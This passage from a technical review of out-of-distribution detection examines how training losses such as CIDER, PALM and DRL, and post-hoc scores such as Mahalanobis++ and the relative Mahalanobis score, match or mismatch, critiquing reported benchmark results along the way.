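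The second pairing is a deliberate match between objective and score. The detector draws a sphere around each intent's mean and rejects queries that fall outside the nearest sphere. The paper adds a training step that makes the classifier sensitive to how much closer a query is to its nearest class mean than to the next nearest. With the same kind of sphere, this raised average accuracy from 80.11% to 81.27% on Banking and from 87.28% to 88.27% on CLINC150. On Banking with 75% of the intents known, accuracy fell slightly, from 81.39% to 81.12%. Matching seems to add about one percentage point here, but the paper does not try the new features with a range of other scores, so the gain could come from a loss that is better in general.

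*Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) matches the objective to the score more closely than UniNL does. It splits each intent into several clusters, trains queries to move towards the nearest cluster centre of their intent, and draws the detection boundaries around those same centres. *DROID* (2025) replaces the separate post-hoc score with one threshold tuned on ID data, but it also trains on synthetic outliers, so it falls outside the setting without outliers.

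The 2026 multi-cluster method involves no training for detection. It takes sentence features from MiniLM, a small pretrained model, splits each intent into two clusters, and measures a test query's distance to each cluster relative to the cluster's size. On Banking with 75% of the intents known, its reported OOD F1 is 86.49, compared with 69.37 for the method with spheres and distance-aware training. The comparison is not quite fair, because the multi-cluster method used some out-of-scope queries to set the width of its boundaries. But if the result holds up, fitting the score to existing features can work at least as well as training the features to suit a score.

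## Can a network be trained so that the score's assumption holds?

UniNL uses nearest neighbours in both its loss and its score, but it does not specify how the features should be distributed. A more direct way to remove the mismatch is to choose a distribution in advance, train the network to produce features that follow it, and then score test inputs by their density under it. Three image methods, CIDER, PALM and DRL, do this to different degrees. All three use the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, a bell-shaped density for vectors of length 1.

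### A bell curve on a sphere

The vMF density of a feature vector z in class c is

p(z | c) = C(κ) exp(κ μ_cᵀz)

The unit vector μ_c is the class's prototype, the direction around which its features cluster. The concentration κ controls how tightly they cluster, and when κ = 0 they are spread evenly over the sphere. The factor C(κ) makes the density integrate to 1.

For vectors of length 1, ‖z − μ_c‖² = 2 − 2μ_cᵀz. The vMF density is therefore a Gaussian with variance 1/κ in every direction, restricted to the unit sphere and rescaled. This assumption is stricter than the Mahalanobis score's, which lets the variance differ between directions as long as all classes share the same covariance matrix. If all classes have the same κ, ranking inputs by their cosine with the nearest prototype gives the same order as ranking them by their highest class density, so this cosine is the natural score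 for vMF features.

In a high-dimensional space, a cluster is tight only if κ is very high. With 128 dimensions and κ = 10, the average cosine between a feature and its prototype is only about 0.08, barely higher than for a random direction. An average cosine of 0.9 requires a κ of about 600.

### CIDER

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced CIDER, which trains an encoder and a projection head with two losses. Both act on the head's 128 outputs after scaling them to length 1. The first is the compactness loss, which for a feature z of class y is

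−log [ exp(μ_yᵀz/τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼᵀz/τ) ], with τ = 1/κ

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the prototypes in place of the classifier's weights. Each prototype is a running average of its class's features, rescaled to length 1 after every update, rather than a parameter learned by gradient descent.

The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. For C classes it is

(1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σⱼ exp(μᵢᵀμⱼ/τ) ], where j runs over the classes other than i

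Moving the prototypes farther apart helps because outliers often fall between known classes. Suppose a network is trained on cats and dogs, and a photograph of a fox lands halfway between their prototypes. If the prototypes are 60 degrees apart, the fox has a cosine of 0.87 with each. If they are 90 degrees apart, the cosine drops to 0.71, and the fox is easier to tell from a typical cat. The benefit is limited, because 100 prototypes cannot all be more than about 90.6 degrees apart.

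Ming and colleagues derive the compactness loss by maximising the likelihood of the class given the feature, so the density of the feature itself does not appear in the loss. They set τ to 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 10. If the features followed a vMF distribution with that κ in 128 dimensions, each class would cover most of the sphere and no classifier could label the features reliably. A network that classifies well must therefore have much tighter classes than κ = 10 implies. Its features might still follow a vMF distribution with a higher κ, but the loss does not measure whether they do.

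CIDER does not use the vMF density for detection either. Its default score is kNN, and Ming and colleagues see it as an advantage that kNN assumes no distribution. Their main comparison therefore measures how well the new loss works with kNN. On CIFAR-100, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.89%, compared with 60.22% for KNN+, which uses the same score on features trained with SupCon. About half of the improvement came from one of the five outlier datasets, LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. On the scene photographs of Places365, FPR95 barely changed and AUROC fell from 77.58% to 73.43%.

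### PALM

CIDER gives each class one prototype, which may be too few for a varied class. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give each class several. Their method, PALM, models a class as a weighted mixture of vMF distributions:

p(z | c) = Σₖ wₖ C(κ) exp(κ μ_{c,k}ᵀz)

This helps in the case that motivated KNN-CL, where a foreign query falls between two groups of queries from one intent. If the groups lie 60 degrees apart, a single prototype sits halfway between them. The intent's own queries then have a cosine of 0.87 to the prototype, while a foreign query at the halfway point has a cosine of 1. With one prototype per group, the intent's own queries have cosines near 1 to their nearest prototype, and the foreign query has 0.87.

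PALM repeats three steps during training. It first assigns each example softly to some of the prototypes of that example's class, giving nearby ones more weight. It then updates the prototypes as running averages of the features assigned to them. Finally, it updates the network with two losses. One is a version of CIDER's compactness loss that adds up each class's weighted prototypes. The other treats prototypes of the same class as positives and those of different classes as negatives. The second loss pulls a class's prototypes together, so it partly counteracts the separation between groups that the mixture is meant to preserve.

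As with SupCon, the losses act on the output of the projection head, but the detector computes its score, such as kNN or Mahalanobis distance, from the features before the head.

### Correctly classified but far from the prototype

Zhang and colleagues argue that CIDER and PALM do not reliably produce the chosen distribution, because both train on the probability of the correct class. For example, if two classes have prototypes at right angles and τ = 0.1, a feature with cosines of 0.9 with its own prototype and 0 with the other has a loss of about 0.0001. A second feature with cosines of 0.5 and −0.4 has the same loss, because the gap between the cosines is also 0.9. But the vMF density with κ = 10 is about 55 times lower at the second feature.

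The objection is correct, but it matters less when there are many classes. With 100 prototypes at right angles, a feature with a cosine of 0.5 to its own prototype and 0 to the rest has a loss of 0.51, while one with a cosine of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.01. Features on a sphere cannot lower the loss by growing longer, so training keeps moving them towards their prototypes. This produces compact classes, though not necessarily vMF-shaped ones.

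Zhang and colleagues propose distributional representation learning (DRL), which makes two changes. First, it lets classes differ in concentration. Features still have length 1, but prototypes can have any length, and the density of class c is proportional to exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²/2τ). Expanding the square shows that this is a vMF distribution with concentration κ_c = ‖μ_c‖/τ, so a longer prototype means a tighter class.

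Once the concentrations differ, the normalising constants no longer cancel. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, consider a point at right angles to the prototypes of a loose class (κ = 2) and a tight one (κ = 20). Without the constants, both classes give this point the same value, exp(0) = 1. With them, the density of the loose class is about 7 million times higher. In d dimensions, the integral that each class must be divided by is

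(2π)^{d/2} I_{d/2−1}(κ) / κ^{d/2−1}

where I is a modified Bessel function, which is awkward to compute during training. (The paper prints this expression upside down, perhaps by mistake.) DRL approximates I by the first term of a series, which is accurate for its 256-dimensional features.

The second change is a term that rewards a high density directly. The network first estimates the probability q(c) that an example belongs to each class, and training then raises

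Σ_c q(c) log p(z | c)

In the two-class example, with κ = 10, this term is about 4 higher for the feature with a cosine of 0.9 than for the one with 0.5, even though their classification losses are equal. DRL adds the term to the classification objective. Half of each training batch also appears in the next one, so the class probabilities come from a recent version of the network. At test time, the detector accepts an input if its density, summed over the classes, exceeds a threshold.

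However, features can have a high density under a distribution without following it. Maximum likelihood normally fits a distribution to fixed data, but here training also moves the features. For any κ, the likelihood is highest when all the features sit exactly on their prototypes, whereas a real vMF sample would be spread around them. Once the features are there, increasing κ raises the density without limit. In 256 dimensions, doubling an already large κ adds about 88 to the log density at the prototype. Zhang and colleagues state that their objective is bounded, but any bound must come from something other than this density, such as the penalty on large weights. The term seems to encourage tighter classes more than it enforces a vMF shape. The paper plots the learned features but does not test whether they fit the distribution.

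### Results for the three methods

Zhang and colleagues compare DRL with the earlier methods on CIFAR. The table gives average FPR95. The last column uses four sets of outliers that resemble CIFAR-100 more closely.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, closer outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 14.56% | 67.16% | 82.23% |
| KNN+ | 13.66% | 60.22% | 78.27% |
| CIDER | 12.95% | 46.89% | 77.88% |
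| PALM | 14.96% | 28.02% | 64.40% |
| DRL | 11.58% | 35.66% | 60.88% |

The paper highlights DRL's 3.38-point lead over PALM on CIFAR-10, but PALM was the weakest of the four rivals in the table on that dataset. DRL's lead over CIDER is only 1.37 points, and it did worse than CIDER on two of the five outlier datasets, SVHN and LSUN. (The average of DRL's five results is actually 11.36%.) The table's result for KNN+ is worse than the 11.07% that Sun and colleagues reported, apparently for the same datasets. Their figure would put KNN+ ahead of DRL, even though KNN+ doesn't model the feature distribution.

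The CIFAR-100 results have a more serious problem. The main table puts DRL 7.64 points behind PALM on FPR95, but an appendix reporting DRL's results over five runs gives an FPR95 exactly 10 points lower on every dataset, which would put DRL 2.36 points ahead. The appendix's AUROC is also exactly 4 points higher on every dataset. Repeated experiments would not produce such constant differences, so at least one of the tables is almost certainly wrong.

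The best evidence for DRL comes from near outliers. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC was 80.93%, compared with 73.30% for CIDER and 72.28% for PALM. CIDER and PALM are both below the 78.0% that Sehwag and colleagues obtained from the softmax probabilities of a cross-entropy network, although the networks differ. Training features to fit a density does not seem to guarantee better detection of near outliers.

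In the ablations, DRL works better when prototypes vary in length than when they all have length 1, and detection gets considerably worse without the overlapping batches. Neither experiment removes the likelihood term, although the objection to CIDER and PALM is mainly an argument for adding it. Zhang and colleagues also do not try kNN or Mahalanobis on DRL's features, so we cannot tell whether the density score benefits more from DRL's training than other scores would.

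Regardless of these comparisons, a density score requires less storage and searching than a kNN score. For CIFAR-100, a kNN detector has to store and search up to 50,000 training features, whereas DRL needs only 100 prototypes.

### Four losses with four natural scores

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared cross-entropy with three other general-purpose losses. They trained the same type of network, a ResNet-18, five times with each loss and used a score that suits the loss's output:

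- Cross-entropy, scored by MSP or by the entropy of the class probabilities.
- Prototype loss, which turns distances to class prototypes into probabilities and adds a small penalty for distance from the correct prototype. It uses MSP or entropy too.
- Triplet loss, which requires an example to be closer to a member of its own class than to a member of another class, by a margin. The score is the distance to the nearest training example.
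- Average precision (AP) loss, which trains each class's output to rank its members above all other examples. The score is entropy.

The table gives mean AUROC for near and far outliers.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23% / 90.98% | 80.94% / 80.46% | 83.54% / 91.16% |
| Prototype | 87.87% / 91.28% | 79.95% / 79.85% | 80.78% / 89.73% |
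| Triplet | 88.85% / 92.25% | 76.95% / 80.50% | 74.44% / 84.70% |
| AP | 88.80% / 92.34% | 79.32% / 77.68% | 82.47% / 90.54% |

Triplet and AP loss lead on CIFAR-10, by about half a point for near outliers and just over one point for far ones. Cross-entropy leads on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it leads for near outliers and is nearly level with triplet loss for far ones. No specialised loss was more reliable than cross-entropy across the three datasets.

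These results provide little evidence about mismatch, because the loss and the score change together. Triplet loss's poor results on ImageNet-200 could come from the features, the nearest-neighbour score or the combination. The features are a likely cause, since triplet loss reached only 68.12% classification accuracy, compared with 86.66% for cross-entropy. Isolating mismatch would require testing every loss with every score, as Mou and colleagues did for intents. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe pairs of losses and scores.

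A loss and a score that seem to belong together can also be mismatched. Triplet loss reaches zero once members of other classes are farther from an example than members of its own class by a large enough margin, however far away its own class is. It therefore does not guarantee the short distances that the score relies on. Prototype loss includes a small penalty that draws features towards their prototypes, but MSP and entropy ignore how far away an input is overall. Suppose the squared distances to two prototypes are 10 and 50 for a known image and 50 and 90 for an outlier. With the study's scaling factor of 0.1, both get a top probability of 0.982, although the distance to the nearest prototype would separate them easily.

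Other choices also limit what the study can show about detection. Genç and colleagues tuned the losses for classification accuracy, which led to a penalty weight of only 0.001 for prototype loss on the two larger datasets. They used held-out outliers to choose between MSP and entropy for cross-entropy and prototype loss, the only losses with that choice. They did not test CIDER, PALM or DRL, so the weak results for prototype loss cannot be assumed to apply to those methods. The study still provides a useful baseline. Ordinary cross-entropy with a score based on class probabilities reached 80.94% on near outliers for CIFAR-100, almost the same as DRL's 80.93%, though DRL used a larger network and was tested only on CIFAR-10 outliers.

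### Changing the loss and the score separately

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons for signals such as heart recordings and motion-sensor data. Its method, HyperTF, has one encoder for the signal over time and another for its frequencies. HyperTF trains both with the same kind of vMF classification loss as CIDER, but learns the prototypes by gradient descent.

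The experiments used 158 datasets from two archives, UCR for single-channel signals and UEA for multichannel signals. Each dataset served in turn as the training data, with the others as outliers. Outlier datasets with the same type of signal as the training data counted as near-OOD. The table gives FPR95 for two scores, kNN and Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, which scales features to length 1 before fitting the means and covariance.

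| Training | Score | UCR near | UCR far | UEA near | UEA far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | kNN | 14.45% | 5.71% | 12.31% | 8.97% |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis++ | 12.93% | 4.30% | 10.03% | 6.66% |
| HyperTF | kNN | 16.76% | 6.04% | 8.60% | 5.99% |
| HyperTF | Mahalanobis++ | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |

The score affects which training method looks better. On UCR, HyperTF does worse than SupCon when both are scored with kNN, but equally well or better when both are scored with Mahalanobis++. In all four columns, switching from kNN to Mahalanobis++ helps HyperTF more than SupCon. We would expect this if vMF training made the features more suitable for a Gaussian score. However, the extra benefit is less than half a point on UEA, and HyperTF also differs from SupCon in having a second encoder.

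An ablation on UEA avoids that problem because it uses a network with one encoder and changes only the classifier, from ordinary cross-entropy to the vMF version.

| Classifier | Near, kNN | Near, Mahalanobis++ | Far, kNN | Far, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 20.71% | 11.22% | 14.73% | 6.56% |
| vMF cross-entropy | 11.64% | 9.05% | 8.35% | 5.90% |

Here kNN benefits far more than the Gaussian score, both in points and as a share of the original error. This reverses the pattern in the previous table, so the two results together do not support a special match between vMF training and the Gaussian score. Perhaps vMF training evens out the spread of the features across directions, so rescaling by the covariance adds less and kNN catches up. If so, the main benefit of this kind of training may be that the choice of score matters less.

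The features evidently did not become fully vMF. Lunardi and colleagues compared eight scores on UEA, using a version of HyperTF that also trained on auxiliary outliers. The cosine with the nearest class mean, the natural score for vMF classes of equal concentration, had an FPR95 of 12.57% on near outliers, compared with 4.94% for Mahalanobis++, which corrects for the covariance. That correction would help little if each class had the same spread in every direction, as vMF classes do. Part of the difference may arise because the scores combine both encoders' features, and one set may be more spread out than the other. MSP failed to detect 84.57% of the near outliers on the same network, so a vMF classifier's probabilities can still be very poor at detection.

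CIDER's advantage over KNN+ also did not extend to near outliers in these archives. Its FPR95 was 15.38% on UCR and 13.81% on UEA, both slightly worse than KNN+'s. Adding a separation loss like CIDER's to HyperTF did not help in the ablations, which casts some doubt on how generally spreading out the prototypes helps.

### Hyperbolic prototypes

Other geometries can suit a score too. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, place class prototypes in a ball where distances grow towards the edge. Along a radius, the step from 0 to 0.1 has length 0.20, while the step from 0.85 to 0.95 has length 1.15. They arrange the prototypes according to a tree of classes, with general categories near the centre and the actual classes near the edge, and train the network to place each image near the prototype of its class. An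 image placed near the centre is about equally far from every class, so its class probabilities are nearly uniform. The layout therefore helps satisfy MSP's assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce uncertain predictions.

On CIFAR-100, this training reduced FPR95 from 58.24% to 49.46% with MSP and from 47.95% to 44.00% with kNN, which Kasarla and colleagues computed with ordinary Euclidean distances. On ImageNet-100, MSP improved slightly, but kNN's FPR95 rose from 37.13% to 45.74%. Several other scores based on Euclidean features improved there, so using Euclidean distances after hyperbolic training may not explain why kNN got worse. Kasarla and colleagues also tried adapting the feature-based scores to hyperbolic space and found no clear difference. They left out the Mahalanobis score because it assumes Euclidean features, so they did not test whether the change of geometry harms it.

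Their experiments do allow a comparison of CIDER and PALM with cross-entropy using kNN throughout, on networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Training | FPR95, all outliers | AUROC, all outliers | AUROC, near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.95% | 83.29% | 78.45% |
| CIDER | 43.24% | 86.18% | 75.43% |
| PALM | 38.27% | 87.76% | 78.96% |
| Hyperbolic | 35.83% | 89.45% | 78.50% |

All three specialised methods beat cross-entropy on the outliers as a whole, but none improves near-OOD AUROC by more than about half a point, and CIDER lowers it by 3 points. The gains come from the far outliers, such as house numbers and textures. The comparison is approximate, because the CIDER and PALM networks are the ones their developers released, and the hyperbolic method uses a class hierarchy that the others lack.

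## Can the mismatch be reduced without retraining?

Retraining is often impractical because many of the strongest networks were trained on data that their users cannot obtain. Users can still adjust the features or the score after training. For the Mahalanobis score, the adjustments that help most deal with differences in feature length and variation unrelated to the known classes.

### How feature length spoils a shared covariance

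Suppose two equally common intents have three-dimensional features with means at (10, 0, 0) and (0, 30, 0). The direction of the features varies by about 0.1 radians (6 degrees) in both intents, but the second intent's features are three times as long, so their spread is three times as large. Along the third axis, the variance is 1 for the first intent and 9 for the second. The Mahalanobis score uses the average, 5, for both.

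| Input | Standard deviations from its nearest class | Third axis adds, raw features | Third axis adds, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier at (10, 0, 4) | 4 | 3.2 | about 14 |
| Ordinary query at (0, 30, 6) | 2 | 7.2 | about 4 |

With raw features, the ordinary query looks more unusual than the outlier. Dividing every feature vector by its length corrects the order, because both intents then have a variance of about 0.01 along the third axis. Length can also vary within a class. This stretches the class along the line through the origin and inflates the shared covariance in that direction for every other class.

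### Scaling the features to length 1

*Mahalanobis++*, the Müller and Hein score used earlier on time series, uses features scaled to length 1. SSD+ and CIDER also score scaled features, but their training losses already use scaled vectors. Müller and Hein apply the scaling to networks that may have been trained without it.

They also found that the lengths of raw feature vectors break the Gaussian assumption, in addition to the heavy tails described earlier. If a class is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, nearly all its feature vectors in a high-dimensional space should have a length close to √(tr S + ‖μ‖²). They fitted the usual model to the 1,024-dimensional features of SwinV2-B and drew artificial features from it. The artificial lengths hardly varied within a class, while the real ones varied widely both within and between classes.

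Scaling also brought each class's variance closer to the shared variance in two of the three models. The difference, measured as a squared relative difference averaged over all directions, fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B, which corresponds to a typical departure of about 50% before scaling and 35% after. It fell from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3 and stayed at 0.05 for ViT-augreg, whose feature lengths were already regular.

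In SwinV2-B, inputs with longer features had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they were outliers. To test this link, Müller and Hein took outliers from NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain no ImageNet classes, and multiplied their features by a constant. The detector caught all of the outliers when their features were doubled in length, but accepted them all when the length was halved. It also accepted a vector of zeros.

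They see that last result as contradicting the picture of tight Gaussian clusters around the class means, but it could also happen with perfectly Gaussian classes. In 1,024 dimensions, an ID input has an average squared distance of 1,024 from its class mean, because each direction adds 1 on average. If the nearest class mean has a squared distance of 100 from the origin, the zero vector scores 100 and looks more familiar than almost any real input, because the score never rejects an input for being too close to a class mean.

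This matters because plain or nearly plain images tend to produce short features. Across 17 types of simple artificial images, the raw score accepted more than 10% of the images for 10 types with a SwinV2 network and for 14 types with a CLIP-trained transformer. With scaled features, the score did not accept more than 10% of the images of any type with either network.

Short features do not explain all of the missed outliers, though. NINCO images often had longer features than ImageNet images, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found for their outliers.

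### Where scaling helps and where it doesn't

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five outlier datasets. Scaling lowered the average FPR95 for 41 of the networks. The table shows some of them, including the three exceptions.

| Network | Raw features | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| EVA02-S | 36.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
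| ViT-B augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Without the SupCon network, the average gain would be more than a point lower, at about 6.6 points. The Mahalanobis score barely worked on that network's raw features. SupCon compares only the directions of the projection head's outputs, so it does little to keep the lengths of the encoder's features regular.

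The two ViT-B networks started from the same pretrained weights. Their fine-tuning differed in learning rate and image augmentation, and only the augreg version has regular feature lengths. The augreg2 version classifies slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 with raw features is more than twice as high. Its FPR95 is still about 10 points higher after scaling, so irregular feature lengths account for only part of the difference.

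Scaling ResNet-50's features lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near outliers but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far ones. The lengths of the features apparently helped to reveal far outliers, and scaling discards those lengths.

On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.52% to 44.13%, and every network improved.

The same experiments weaken the earlier case for kNN. With scaled features, the Mahalanobis score beat kNN on all 44 ImageNet networks, with an average FPR95 of 34.9% against kNN's 48.9%. Some of kNN's advantage in previous comparisons may have come from feature scaling, which Sun and colleagues built into kNN but the ordinary Mahalanobis score lacks.

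### Subtracting what all classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, leave the features alone and change the score. They fit a second Gaussian to all ID features regardless of class, with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀, and subtract the distance to it:

r(h) = minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μⱼ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀS₀⁻¹(h − μ₀)

This is the relative Mahalanobis score. Up to a constant and a factor of −½, it is the log of the ratio of the nearest class's density to the density of the ID data as a whole. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the second Gaussian as a model of the background.

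The subtraction removes directions that do not separate the classes. The overall covariance S₀ equals S + B, where B is the covariance of the class means. We can choose axes in which S is the identity and B is diagonal, with entries bᵢ. If the input has coordinate xᵢ, the nearest class mean mᵢ and the overall mean cᵢ, then direction i contributes

(xᵢ − mᵢ)² − (xᵢ − cᵢ)²/(1 + bᵢ)

When all class means coincide, bᵢ is 0 and mᵢ equals cᵢ, so the two terms cancel for any input. When the means are far apart, for example with bᵢ = 99, the second term is divided by 100 and barely changes the class distance.

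The means of K classes can differ in at most K − 1 directions, so for the bank's 77 intents at least 692 of the 768 directions cancel. If the features fit the Gaussian model, these are the same directions that cross-entropy doesn't control.

Cancelling the directions that do not separate intents can reveal a small deviation in those that do. Under the Gaussian model, the full squared distance of an in-distribution query has a standard deviation of about 39, so an outlier that adds 50 to it in the directions that separate intents is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Cancelling the other directions reduces the standard deviation to below 20.

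The relative score cannot detect an outlier that differs only in the cancelled directions. Müller and Hein's results suggest that this happens in practice. Across their 44 networks, the relative score lowered average FPR95 on near outliers from 62.5% to 58.8%, but their overall averages imply that it raised FPR95 slightly on far outliers, from about 29% to 30%. The effect was much larger for ResNet-101, where near FPR95 fell from 73.1% to 62.8% while far FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 50.8%. This network has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 1,049 directions cancel, whereas a transformer with 768 features need not have any cancelled directions.

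Ren and colleagues designed the score for near outliers. They report that it outperformed the ordinary Mahalanobis score on CLINC150, on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and on genetic sequences, where AUROC rose by as much as 15%.

*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) separates the same two kinds of direction but keeps both. It first rescales the features so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity. It then measures the distance a to the nearest class mean in the directions that best separate the classes, and the distance b to the overall mean in the remaining directions. If the class means coincide in the remaining directions, the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance is a² + b². WDiscOOD instead uses a + αb, where α sets the weight of b.

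On a ResNet-50, WDiscOOD averaged an FPR95 of 49.85%, compared with 53.20% for Mahalanobis. On a transformer, the gap was under one percentage point. The second part of WDiscOOD alone reached an AUROC of 86.56% on the ResNet, almost the same as the whole Mahalanobis score (86.64%). The directions that the relative score cancels can evidently hold a lot of information about outliers.

### A benchmark of pretrained networks

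*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compares the ordinary and relative scores on 22 pretrained image transformers. The ID dataset was ImageNet with its usual 1,000 classes, and the outliers came from the same five datasets that Müller and Hein used. Five of the networks had not been fine-tuned on those classes, although some of these had been trained on a larger set of labels. The table shows average FPR95.

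| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2, 21,000 classes | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| ViT, 21,000 classes | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| EVA02, 21,000 classes | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02, no labels | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| DINOv2, no labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| Average of 17 fine-tuned networks | 38.9% | 38.3% |

The relative score improved detection by 13 points on average for the first four networks, but by less than one point for the fine-tuned ones, six of which got slightly worse. The cancellation argument may explain the difference. If a network has not learned to focus on the 1,000 classes, its features probably vary more in directions unrelated to them, so the relative score has more to remove. DINOv2 does not fit this explanation, because it was not fine-tuned either and the relative score made its detection almost 8 points worse.

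Janiak and colleagues also split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions and recomputed detection with only some of them. The number of directions needed to come close to a network's best result ranged from a few to most of them. For the ViT trained on 21,000 classes, the directions with the least variance contributed most to detection. So no single group of directions could be safely discarded in every network.

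### Choosing how much length to keep

Scaling to length 1 removes all differences in length. Janiak and colleagues replace it with an adjustable version:

φ(z) = z/‖z‖^β

Dividing z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). For two vectors of lengths 10 and 30, β = 0 changes nothing, β = 0.5 gives lengths of about 3.2 and 5.5, and β = 1 makes both lengths 1. A negative β increases the difference in length, while a β above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

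The best β differed between networks and between outlier datasets. To choose it without outliers, they use two measurements of the ID features. The first is the local intrinsic dimension m, which estimates how many directions the data fill around a typical point. If rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, then with 50 neighbours

m = −1 / [(1/50) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r₅₀)]

If the data locally fill m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵐ.

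The second measurement is the slope s of the within-class spectrum. This is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances of the within-class covariance, ranked from largest to smallest. With 768 directions and a slope of −0.005, the largest variance on the line is about 46 times the smallest. The predictor is the product m|s|.

Across networks with unmodified features, a lower product went with better detection. Janiak and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which classes can be looser when the features fill more dimensions. But a trade-off would favour balancing the two quantities, whereas "lower is better" favours reducing both. They had also compared about a dozen statistics, most of them for three covariance matrices, on roughly twenty networks, so some would correlate well with detection by chance.

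The rule for choosing β within one network is different. They compute m|s| for values of β between −2 and 2, average its values at β = −2 and β = 2, and pick the interior β where m|s| is farthest from that average. For most networks, this β gives the highest m|s|, even though a low m|s| predicted good detection across networks. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold within one. Once fixed, the rule needs no outliers, but its success on these networks is weaker evidence than a test on new networks would be.

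They also offer a partial explanation based on how much the scores of ID inputs vary. Any squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the deviation from the mean multiplied by a stretch factor, which is large when the deviation lies in low-variance directions. Radial scaling changes how much both factors vary between inputs. They tried to track the total variation as β changes with a formula based on m, s and how far the spectrum bends away from a straight line. Under the setting used for m, the formula's median rank correlation with that variation was 0.54, even though they fitted its three weights separately for each network. The formula also leaves out outliers, whose scores may change with β too.

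The table gives average FPR95 over 21 networks.

| Score | Raw features (β = 0) | Length 1 (β = 1) | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

Choosing β improved on scaling to length 1 by only 0.4 points for Mahalanobis and 0.2 for the relative score. For Mahalanobis, choosing β beat length 1 on 13 networks, tied on two and lost on six. Its largest gain over length 1 was 4 points, on the EVA02 network trained without labels (40.6% with β chosen, 44.6% with length 1 and 53.4% with raw features). On the base and large augreg networks pretrained on 21,000 classes, the kind that scaling had harmed in Müller and Hein's tests, it was about 3 points better than length 1 but no better than raw features. On a large EVA02 network, it was 2.4 points worse than length 1.

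The absolute figures from the two groups are not comparable. For what appears to be the same ViT-B augreg network, Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% classification accuracy and an FPR95 of 35.7% with raw features, while Müller and Hein report 84.5% and 25.7%.

### Did the features become more Gaussian?

Müller and Hein attribute the gains from scaling to a better Gaussian fit, and *MahaVar* repeats this explanation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say only that scaling removes the score's dependence on feature length. The evidence better supports this narrower description.

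Scaling did improve the fit. In the directions that Müller and Hein plotted, it brought the tails closer to those of a Gaussian, and it made the class variances more alike in every network they measured except ViT-augreg. The ID test images that the SwinV2-B detector wrongly rejected came from 634 classes before scaling and 728 after, which suggests that the errors were less concentrated in a few badly fitted classes. If every class had the same rejection rate, about 920 classes would appear, so the shared covariance still fitted some classes poorly.

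But networks whose fit improved more did not reliably gain more in detection. Müller and Hein report the variance measure for ten networks besides ViT-augreg. Across these ten, the correlation between the fall in that measure and the fall in FPR95 is only about 0.14. In a ViT fine-tuned with another recipe, miil, the variance measure fell the least, from 0.12 to 0.09, while FPR95 fell the most, from 47.1% to 30.4%. Ten networks are too few to rule out a relationship, and the measure doesn't cover the tails, but a better fit on average is not enough to explain the gains.

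Detection can improve without any change to the features. The relative score cut the FPR95 of the EVA02 network trained on 21,000 classes by almost 20 points without changing how Gaussian its features were.

Janiak and colleagues found that the best value of β also varies widely between outlier datasets. In some cases it is negative, which exaggerates differences in length. If only the Gaussian fit mattered, the same β would be best for every outlier dataset, because how Gaussian the ID features are depends only on the network and β. Whether length is harmful variation or a useful signal therefore depends partly on the outliers.

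## Does fine-tuning a pretrained language model help or harm detection?

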